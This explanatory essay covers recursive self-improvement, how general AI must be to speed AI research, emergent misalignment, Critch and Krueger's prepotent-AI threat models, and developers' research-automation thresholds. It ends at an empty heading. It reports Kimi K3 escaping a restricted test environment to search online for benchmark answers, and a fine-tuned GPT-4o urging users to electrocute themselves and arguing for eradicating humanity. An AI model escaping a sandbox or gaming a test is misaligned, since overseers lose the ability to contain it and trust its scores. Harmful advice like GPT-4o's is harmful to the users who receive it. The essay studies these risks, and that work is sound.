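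The measurements could mislead as well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, progress after GPT-4 would look slower than it was and the break in 2026 would look sharper. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI's admission that it tested on only a small amount of text, but doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

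Anthropic's record gives some reason to agree with him. In December, Kaplan replied to Pachocki by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased model from November has a sharply lower loss and is much more capable than Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models each took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, in many cases far less. Larger training runs may therefore explain less of the progress than outsiders had assumed, and better data and algorithms may explain more, but those can come from people as well as from AI.

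The loss is also an incomplete measure of progress because it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equally good pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of all downloadable reasoning models.

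Broad measures of capability don't show a similar break in the trend, as they should if OpenAI's models had begun to improve seven times as fast overall. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more output while working on a problem. A model with much better pretraining could then score only slightly higher if it made poorer use of that extra output.

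Pachocki expects AI to transform pretraining research. He thinks it could conceivably bring a flood of fundamental advances, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. That he places this in the future suggests AI had not already caused most of the fall in 2026.

### Better ways to measure it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes that companies and independent organisations track several metrics, because no single number can show both how much research AI does and whether that makes the research faster. One metric is how researchers divide their time. If they used to spend most of the week programming and now spend it checking AI's experiments, AI has changed their work even if the amount of code stays the same. Another is the share of research spending that goes on compute and other capital instead of wages. This should rise as AI replaces people, but it also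 rises when experiments get larger, so it is useful only alongside other measures. The paper also proposes that companies record incidents in which AI systems undermine the work or its oversight, since faster research is less valuable if nobody can trust the results.

Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. The ratings would show if, say, AI did nearly all the programming but chose almost none of the experiments. But they are Epoch's own judgements, and their average would be misleading if one task with a low rating slowed down all the others.

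Anthropic proposes publishing the share of research that AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The compute figures would help outsiders interpret AI's share of the research. If AI leads a quarter of the projects but uses only a hundredth of the compute for experiments, the company probably doesn't yet trust it with the most important projects.

### Which kind of self-improvement is this?

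The evidence supports the modest kind of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up human researchers and the better models they build then help them more. The case that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic is fairly strong, because an outside organisation with access to internal data reached that conclusion and could rule out faster growth in compute as the explanation. The evidence for the recursive part, that each model adds more than the last, is weaker. Claude's growing share of research and METR's estimate both support it, but the size of the gain is very uncertain because Anthropic uses its own models as judges and reasoning training may also have had an effect.

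There is no good evidence yet of AI that designs and builds its successor without people. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest in form, but it never changes its underlying model. The figures also don't show that progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or chips, since the leading companies have kept adding both. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but that is a forecast about a company whose resources are still growing.

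A company could test for recursive self-improvement with a yearly trial. Randomly chosen research teams would go back to the previous year's model for a month while the others used the newest one, with the same staff and compute. If the teams with the newest model make much more progress, and the gap is wider than in the previous year's trial, then each generation of AI is adding more to research than the one before.

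## Does self-improvement need general intelligence?

The machine in Good's 1965 argument is already better than people at every intellectual activity when it starts designing its successors. But the argument depends on only one of those abilities, designing machines. A machine that excelled at that could start the same process even if it were very bad at law or poetry.

In many later accounts, as in Good's, general intelligence comes first and self-improvement follows. Genewein and colleagues list recursive improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with more compute, new kinds of AI and large groups of agents.

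An AI system can help improve AI without being general, and some very narrow programs already have. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) cites programs from 2017 that searched for better neural-network designs and training algorithms. People had to define the range of designs to search, so the programs did only a small part of the research.

### Drexler's argument

K. Eric Drexler argued that AI could eventually automate all of AI research without any single general agent. He reasoned that advances in AI will let people automate more and more human tasks, eventually including whatever people still do in AI research.

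He describes these research tasks as loosely connected and says "none requires universal competence". One service could develop training algorithms while others wrote benchmarks, searched for network architectures or designed chips. Each would use what the others produced, so together the services would get better at making AI even if none of them rewrote itself.

Drexler also points out that in the usual stories of runaway AI, skill at developing AI comes before the general abilities that make the system dangerous. A company with such a system could use that skill in ordinary research tools, and would have little reason to confine it to an agent that works on itself.

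Drexler's reasoning starts from the premise that AI can automate every human task. It therefore supports the conclusion that AI research will be automated eventually, but not that this will happen before AI can do most other work. Drexler accepts that a collection of services that could do every human task would also be general as a whole. He defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and thinks a collection of services could have it.

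The company with fifty specialist programs had to build another from scratch when its customer wanted to sort insurance claims. Suppose its product also included development services that collect sample claims, choose a design, train a program and test it. The customer would get her claims sorted, even though no single program in the product is general. If the development services reused parts of the existing programs, such as one that reads forms, they would need fewer sample claims, and the product as a whole could meet the transfer-based definition of AGI.

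### Is research already a broad skill?

Richard Ngo replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. His example was writing the reply itself, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations, essays and background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the job of understanding an idea, or how a service that understood it would work with another that wrote the reply.

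When an AI experiment fails, the idea may be wrong, the code may have a bug, or the model may be too small. Someone who understands only one of these possibilities is likely to misdiagnose the failure.

Ngo added that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it may be more efficient to build one system that has them all. Combining services to do an unfamiliar job also takes a broad understanding of the world. He guessed that Drexler would want to build the system that combines services out of narrower services too. If so, they disagree about whether such an arrangement could compete with a unified system.

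Events since 2019 mostly support Ngo on this point. The Claude models that write most of Anthropic's code can also translate a letter or explain a contract, and developers often build specialised research tools by giving a general model a narrow job. This suggests that broad training is a good way to produce a research assistant, but not that it is the only way. Drexler had also allowed for services with broad knowledge. For example, a service that only translates may still need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology.

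Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes a related argument about research in general, that by the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will be able to do most other jobs as well. It lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judges that abstract reasoning is enough for only six of them, including just one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Companies also have more to gain from automating ordinary work, since spending on labour in general is about 20 times spending on research labour.

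Medical research is a poor guide to AI research, however, because it requires physical materials such as tissue samples, while AI researchers do most of their work on computers. AI companies also have a special reason to automate AI research early, since it could help them build better models. Epoch AI is more convincing about the skills that both kinds of research require, such as sustaining a long, complex project and coordinating with a team. An AI with those skills would be useful in almost any office, but it could still be bad at treating patients or persuading voters.

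These replies are also mainly about automating all the research. An AI that does only part of it can still speed it up, but the people doing the rest will eventually limit the pace. How general the AI has to be depends on which part it does. Making a program run faster takes little knowledge of the world, but deciding what the next model should be good at requires knowing what doctors and engineers need, or at least who to ask.

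### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues build this difference into their growth model. They call a capability narrow if it helps to improve AI algorithms, and broad if it affects economic output. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities, so broad ones don't appear in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. AI could improve at AI research at an accelerating rate while its usefulness elsewhere grew slowly.

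For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the gains have to keep reaching them. The pass-through is the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The pass-through can itself change as efficiency grows, and Cunningham and colleagues call its elasticity to efficiency the superelasticity. Broad capabilities accelerate if:

total elasticity of the narrow loop + superelasticity > 1

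Suppose the narrow loop has a total elasticity of 1.1, so each doubling of efficiency takes 7% less time than the last. The first doubling takes a year and raises broad capability by 10%. If the superelasticity is −0.2, each doubling adds about 13% less to broad capability than the one before, and the total elasticity and superelasticity sum to only 0.9. By the tenth doubling, efficiency is doubling in about six months, but broad capability is growing by only about 5% a year.

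The pass-through might fall like this if more compute were enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but a shortage of data limited it in other practical work. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Their best guess, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability, is that the superelasticity is close to zero, since scores have risen steadily as compute has multiplied. But the index is built from benchmarks, so it may miss the messier work the broad category is meant to include.

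In the near term, they think progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. They admit that this division is too simple, since the easily checked tasks on which AI would improve fastest probably include much of mathematics and programming, which also matter outside AI research.

### How research gains could spread

Whether narrow gains become broad ones is a question of transfer from AI research to tasks such as medicine, persuasion or engineering. A model that practises AI research might itself become better at medicine, perhaps because it has learned to check its reasoning. The experiments with mathematics and code suggest that such gains are possible but unreliable.

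The model might instead discover a training method that produces a better medical model, while learning nothing about medicine itself. It wouldn't need to be good at medicine, just as a violin maker doesn't have to play well. Sunehag gives an example from chess. Strong programs often consult a table of results for positions with only a few pieces left. Building the table is a different task from using it in a game, and playing games is not the most efficient way to build one.

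In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether skill at improving AI systems carries over from one subject to another. Practice at programming makes the Darwin Gödel Machine better at modifying itself only because self-modification is also a programming task. If the system practised poetry instead, it might write better poems without getting better at rewriting its own code.

They therefore gave each agent two parts, one that does the task and one that modifies the whole agent, including itself. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. After 100 rounds, the median score was 0.71. When the researchers kept the modifying part in its original form, the median stayed at zero. (The agent started at zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from fixing that.)

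The researchers then had agents that had practised reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots build new agents to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds the practised agents produced much better graders, while the original agent's median gain was zero. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part of the agent that makes modifications, which had learned methods useful in any subject, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking performance.

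This is good evidence that skill at improving agents can transfer between subjects, but the agents relied on general-purpose language models that stayed fixed. Those models had probably already been trained on a lot of mathematics, and an improver with a narrower model might have done much worse. Zhang and colleagues also say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

### Two invented cases

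Suppose a company has a model called Wren that helps with its research. In one case, Wren practises thousands of AI research problems with automatic checks, such as speeding up programs and finding bugs in training runs. In the other, Wren discovers a training method that learns as much from half the data on most subjects, and the company uses it to retrain Wren on the same material as before. The scores might look like this:

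| Test | Original Wren | After practising AI research | After retraining with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 40% | 65% | 52% |
| Medicine | 50% | 51% | 61% |
| Engineering | 42% | 45% | 54% |
| Persuasion | 45% | 44% | 48% |

Someone who saw only the AI research scores would think practice had produced the more important advance. Practice might well speed up the company's next round of research more than the new method would, but doctors and engineers using Wren would hardly notice the difference. The new method helps them and also makes Wren a better researcher. It helps less with persuasion in this example because the company has little data on what changes people's minds, and a more efficient method can't supply information missing from the data.

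Practice could also lead to the broader kind of advance later, because the Wren that scores 65% might be the first version good enough to discover the new method. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar possibility, where a narrow system trying to raise benchmark scores discovers algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use.

### Telling the cases apart

Models' scores in different subjects usually rise together. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares scores in programming and science for 34 leading models from 10 companies and finds a correlation of 0.72, though the pattern differs between companies. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which the average correlations between benchmarks were 0.56 and 0.73.

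We would expect these correlations if most advances were broad, but they don't show that improvement in one subject causes improvement in another. Training a larger model on more data usually raises both scores. In the study with the average of 0.56, the ability that explained the largest share of the common variation (33%) correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Companies also train the same model separately on programming and science, which would raise both scores even without transfer between the two subjects.

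Comparing a model before and after a change is more informative. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compared models before and after developers tuned them for SWE-bench, the collection of real software problems. The tuned models showed little or no consistent gain on two other sets of programming tasks, and some did much worse than the originals because they stopped following instructions. Improvement can therefore be narrow even within programming. The paper also found that stronger models tend to beat weaker ones on most programming tasks, so narrow tuning and broad progress can happen at the same time.

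The company could retrain two copies of Wren with the same data and compute, one with the new method and one with the old, and test both on subjects it had not used to choose the method. It could also count the examples each copy needs to learn something new. If the copy trained with the old method needs 10,000 labelled scans to recognise a rare disease and the other needs 5,000, the new method has probably made Wren better at learning, whereas practice at research alone might not have reduced the number.

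Economic data would be a slower and less reliable test. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. That could mean AI's gains have been narrow, or that firms are slow to change how they work.

None of these tests would detect research skill that helps other fields only through the models it helps to build. The company could test for this by giving the original Wren and the one that practised AI research the same medical data and the same budget, and asking each to train a separate model to read scans. The two Wrens' own medical scores are almost equal, at 50% and 51%. If the practised Wren repeatedly built the better scan reader, its research skill would be improving medical AI even though it had learned almost no medicine.

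## Do these definitions pick out the AI systems that are dangerous?

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that AI could cause human extinction without superintelligence, and even without AGI, by which they mean roughly AI with fully general reasoning. They thought a few specific abilities might be enough, although they considered the AI systems of 2020 far too limited. People often treat AGI as the point at which AI could threaten humanity, but if Critch and Krueger are right, people who watch only for AGI could miss the danger.

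### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger worry about AI they call "prepotent". Deploying a prepotent system would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The transformation would also be unstoppable, meaning that no group of people alive at the time could halt or reverse it, even if everyone agreed that they should. It would still count as unstoppable if people could change its direction.

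The condition about the size of the change roughly matches "transformative AI", a term Critch and Krueger take from the funder Open Philanthropy. Prepotent AI is transformative AI that people can't stop. AI that took over most office and factory work within a decade might be transformative, but it wouldn't be prepotent if governments could still switch the systems off and send people back to work.

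A prepotent system wouldn't necessarily kill anyone. Critch and Krueger expect it to because people need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would eventually remove something people need. They compare an arbitrarily chosen prepotent system to an arbitrarily chosen planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But developers train systems to be useful to people, so the choice isn't arbitrary, and Critch and Krueger leave open how much care would make a prepotent system survivable. Their argument is a good reason to take great care, but we can't use it to estimate how likely extinction is.

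They name three abilities, any one of which might make an AI system prepotent:

- Technological autonomy means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals. Such a system could build prepotent AI. It could also expand its own research and industry until people were as powerless against it as other animals are against ours.
- Replication speed means copying itself and using up physical resources too quickly for people to intervene.
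- Social acumen means manipulating countries into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger give the example of the Holocaust, which they attribute largely to one person's influential use of language at a time of geopolitical unrest.

They illustrate replication with a virus. It takes apart its host's cells for material to make more viruses, and the host can die as a side effect. The virus only has to solve one specific problem, getting past the immune system, so it doesn't have to be more intelligent than the host.

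The comparison shows that destroying something doesn't require general intelligence, but the three abilities don't equally support the claim about AGI. A system that could outdo all the top scientists and engineers together would count as an AGI under most definitions. Manipulating a government probably takes a good knowledge of its politics, economy and people. Only replication could clearly be a narrow skill. Critch and Krueger therefore make a stronger case that extinction doesn't require superintelligence than that it doesn't require AGI.

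### Generality and danger

Generality and danger are easier to compare if the standard for danger is lower than prepotence. In this table, a system is dangerous if it could cause serious, large-scale harm, whether through misuse or by going wrong.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model that can write software, analyse financial documents and break into computer networks | IMPALA, DeepMind's Atari-playing system |
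| Not general | The share-trading programs involved in the "flash crash" of 2010 | AlphaGo, which only plays Go |

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes, then recovered most of their losses the same day. Critch and Krueger attribute the crash to automated trading systems that belonged to competing firms. The programs needed no skill beyond trading, and the harm came from how they reacted to one another. But a brief market crash is very far from extinction. Although narrow systems have done widespread damage, people have been able to stop all of them so far.

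IMPALA is general only on the lenient reading of the transfer-based definition. On a stricter reading, it is much harder to find a system that is general but not dangerous. A system that could quickly learn almost any job could probably learn some harmful ones too, and whether it stayed harmless would depend on how people trained it and what they let it do.

### Is self-improvement dangerous in itself?

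AlphaZero counts as RSI under Genewein and colleagues' broad definition, but it only became very good at board games. A model that can break into networks is dangerous even if it never improves itself.

RSI is often dangerous only because it leaves people less time to respond. Suppose a developer needs six months to discover a dangerous ability in a new model and build a safeguard against it. If a new model comes out every year, the safeguard is ready six months before the next one. If models come out every two months, the first model's safeguard is ready only when the fourth model arrives.

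Google DeepMind plans for this possibility in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which warns that automated research could leave "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react, so AI may have to do more of the safety work as well. The plan assumes that capabilities won't jump suddenly relative to inputs such as compute and research effort. If that is right, problems will still appear one after another, but developers will have to test and fix each model much faster. RSI would then be dangerous mainly if it sped up research on capabilities more than research on safeguards.

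*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes this difference as a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it. Knowing whether the gap is widening isn't enough to tell whether AI is dangerous, because existing safeguards may have plenty of margin or may already be inadequate. Nobody has a common scale for measuring capability and control, so the gap can help organise questions, but regulators can't measure it.

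Self-improvement can also be dangerous in itself. If a system keeps improving after its release, the tests its developer ran beforehand no longer apply. Critch and Krueger imagine a company using an AI system to manage machine-learning projects online. The system lacks one ability it would need to be prepotent. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies the missing ability, and the system finds and uses it. Neither group built a prepotent system or was responsible for checking the combination.

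The improvement process could also do damage directly. An AI that expanded its own research might need more and more land, electricity and raw materials. If people couldn't stop it, they could lose the resources they need to live, even if nobody used the better AI it produced.

### The case for using generality as a warning

The virus comparison leaves out much of what protects humanity. Viruses rarely wipe out a species. People isolate patients and develop vaccines, and some people live where the virus doesn't reach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival in scattered places would all fail. A narrow system has few ways to get round a new defence, whereas a general one might notice what people were doing and try something else.

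Generality also lets a system combine skills, and many harmful projects need several. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. K3 performed significantly below the leading models. TechInformed reports that in a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 got to step 17 on average, while the leading American models got to step 28.5. The later steps required longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A program that could do only one of the steps, however well, could not have carried out the attack alone.

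K3 also got round an obstacle. In August 2026 it escaped from a restricted test environment and looked online for a benchmark's answers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The people who built the environment presumably hadn't meant to leave a way out.

Perhaps the best reason to care about generality is that transfer can give a system dangerous abilities that nobody set out to teach it. A developer can make a fairly complete list of what a chess program can do. But if a model gains abilities by generalising, as in Ngo's second route to broad competence, its developer can't work out everything it can do from the tasks it was trained on.

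### What happened when Moonshot removed the hacking data

K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, provides an unusually direct test. Moonshot released it in October 2026 and published its weights (its parameters) the next month, so anyone can now download and modify it. The company explains in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) that it didn't want to release a model that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". So it removed security-related material from the training data and the reinforcement-learning tasks, but kept ordinary programming.

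Moonshot then compared the released model with a similar version trained without those cuts. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code, a short hint and three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the version trained on security material solved 90.5%, and the released model solved 81.0%.

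Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. The simplest explanation is that practice at ordinary programming transferred to hacking, since both involve finding flaws in code. This would be positive transfer with a harmful result.

K3.1 Pro may have become better at hacking for other reasons. It started from the same base model as K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and filtering the later training wouldn't remove what the base model had learned. The extra reinforcement learning may have brought out that old knowledge, as it seems to have done with mathematics in other models. The filter may also have missed some material, since an ordinary report of a software bug can explain how to exploit it. K3.1 Pro also practised tasks from hundreds of areas, so it may have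 improved at hacking because it became better at long, difficult jobs of any kind.

Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That conclusion is too strong for the version that scored 90.5%, because he also reports that its reinforcement learning included security tasks. It is closer to the truth for the released model, if the filter worked well.

Which explanation is right makes no difference to someone who wants to break into a network, but it should matter to a developer. If the ability came from knowledge learned in pretraining, the developer could filter the pretraining data as well. If it came from programming skill, removing it might require making the model worse at programming, which few companies would accept. Training two models from scratch, one without security material at any stage, would help distinguish these possibilities, but it would be very expensive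 at this scale.

Kimi's remaining ability is considerable, wherever it came from. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed AISI's hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only in June. Anthropic controls the computers that run Mythos 5, but people who have downloaded Kimi can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall their copies.

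### When bad behaviour spreads

Bad behaviour, like ability, can spread from one task to another. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave worse on unrelated ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original discovery, in which researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then told some users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money, and argued for eradicating humanity.

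Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. They scored each model by dividing the increase in its rate of bad behaviour by the largest increase possible. A model that behaves badly 20% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards has gained 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, so it scores 0.5. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306 and Gemma-4-31B 0.079, with no clear relationship to size. Ministral also became less capable, so some of its bad answers may just have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001, possibly because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual design unchanged.

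Researchers disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that fine-tuning strengthens a "persona" the model already had, represented by a few patterns in its internal activity. Suppressing those patterns during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced broad misalignment. The paper also cites an earlier finding that the effect largely disappears when the same insecure code is presented as material for a security course. How a model generalizes from fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on the purpose the examples imply as well as their content.

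In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation and treat emergent misalignment as ordinary, predictable transfer. They measured the distance between the original model's internal representation of each test question and its representation of the fine-tuning data. The shorter the distance, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be (average correlation −0.73). Putting the same content into a different format, such as code instead of advice, cut misalignment by about half on average.

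The effect may also be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once. It concludes that seemingly minor features of the data matter a great deal.

These findings partly support the case for generality. A Go program fine-tuned on bad moves will only play Go badly, while a model that handles many subjects can carry a fault from one to another. But the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested all handle many subjects, and some were far more susceptible than others. Generality seems to make this spread possible but not to determine how much occurs. The transfer-based definition doesn't cover the spread of faults, because it is about how well a system performs, not whether it still behaves well.

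### What neither definition mentions

Suppose a student runs one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro on an offline computer to find bugs in her own program, while a criminal group runs 10,000 copies of the same model, all connected to the internet. The model is equally general in both cases and isn't improving itself in either, but only the criminals' copies are a threat to anyone else.

One difference is the goal. A system could learn every task equally well whether its goal was to protect hospitals' computers or to shut them down. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes misuse, where a user wants to cause harm, from misalignment, where the AI knowingly does something harmful that its developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind wrote it about AGI, but notes that these categories apply to harm from AI in general.

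Access to tools and resources matters as much as skill. TechInformed quotes the UK and US agencies' conclusion that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", but someone had directed it to do so and given it initial access to the network. A system with the same skill but no connection could not use it to attack anyone. A less skilled system might do more damage if it had a bank account or controlled a factory.

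Running many copies can make up for a low success rate. If one in a thousand attempted break-ins succeeds, the student's single copy would probably fail even if she connected it and had it try once. With 10,000 copies making one attempt each, the criminals can expect about ten successes.

Autonomy, the extent to which a system acts without anyone's approval, determines whether a person has a chance to catch a mistake, but a criminal could approve every harmful step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against treating autonomy as necessary for a system to be dangerous, because people can do severe harm with systems that have very little of it.

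People's dependence on a system can make it dangerous even if it never attacks anything. A hospital that has dismissed its administrators and lost its paper records can't easily switch off a scheduling program that starts making mistakes. Critch and Krueger describe an extreme version, in which automated companies mine, manufacture and trade among themselves until they no longer need human workers or customers. People would lose their bargaining power, and the companies' pollution and resource use could eventually make the Earth uninhabitable without any company intending it. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch names side effects of competition among many AI systems and their owners as the most likely source of extinction risk.

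Dependence also means a system can become prepotent without changing. If a war or years of neglect destroyed people's ability to run the economy without the system, they might no longer be able to stop it, even if they could once have shut it down. Tests of general intelligence and measurements of self-improvement would not detect this change, because it would be in people's abilities rather than in the system.

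### What each definition is good for

The transfer-based definition is useful for deciding what to test. If a model transfers what it learns, its developer should test it for hacking even if it was trained only on ordinary programming, and should check its behaviour on unrelated subjects after fine-tuning. The definition is much less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model. It would probably classify K3 and K3.1 Pro the same way, yet one solved a third of Moonshot's hacking tasks and the other four-fifths.

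Measuring RSI helps people decide how quickly they need to act. A company whose AI is speeding up its research should test its models more often and prepare safeguards earlier. But the company can't learn which abilities to prepare for by measuring the acceleration, so it would need separate tests to find out whether its models were getting better at medicine or at hacking.

Prepotence comes closer to describing what people fear, but it is very hard to test for, because deploying a system to see whether all of humanity could stop it would be unsafe. A tester can instead measure how fast copies of a system spread through an isolated network and how long a team of defenders takes to remove them. Several companies' safety policies set thresholds for specific dangerous abilities like these.

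## What thresholds do developers and lawmakers use?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that automates or speeds up AI research, as well as for abilities such as hacking. Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on generality, which they define by the range of tasks a model can do. None of these rules requires positive transfer.

### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy that took effect in July, the company considers its threshold for automated AI research met in either of two cases:

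- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress has doubled in pace, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research plausibly explains much of the change, so that further acceleration seems likely.

In the second case, the new pace must be double the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much to its research. It must also be double the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help.

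Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' output. Anthropic gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold a year. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. If compute still tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient that year, which would take three years at the original rate.

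Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to achieve this. In her simple model, they have to work four times as fast to double the rate at which algorithms improve, because they also need compute for experiments. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast therefore requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so she guesses that sustaining the doubled rate now takes about a tenfold speed-up, though she calls this very uncertain.

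Anthropic also used to have a lower threshold, for AI that could fully automate entry-level research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic says in it that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

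The July revision addressed the case where AI speeds up research only enough to offset its growing difficulty. Suppose people alone would make only half as much progress as last year, and AI makes up the difference. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because the trend might just continue. The company wants to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and acknowledges that it has been hard to turn this into a test.

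Anthropic's published findings changed quickly in the autumn. In September it rated the risk from automated research as low for Claude Mythos 5.1, which it considered well below the level of its human researchers and engineers. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic then told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

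Others think Anthropic crossed the threshold earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, concludes from the public evidence that Anthropic has crossed it. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) rejects the finding that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold, because METR had estimated days earlier that Anthropic's research was moving about 1.9 times as fast.

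The difference between 1.9 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in Anthropic's private August report. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all its critical AI-development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, including misconduct by staff or AI systems. It will also look for new ways to protect its models from theft, test their alignment, and publish risk reports with outside review. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, such as controls that even a chief executive couldn't bypass, but doesn't promise to follow all of them if competitors don't. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised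 to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It now promises to delay development only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained.

Even the outside review may not be compulsory yet. The detailed rules require it when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Read literally, they don't require it of a company that has crossed the threshold because of models it hasn't built.

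### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

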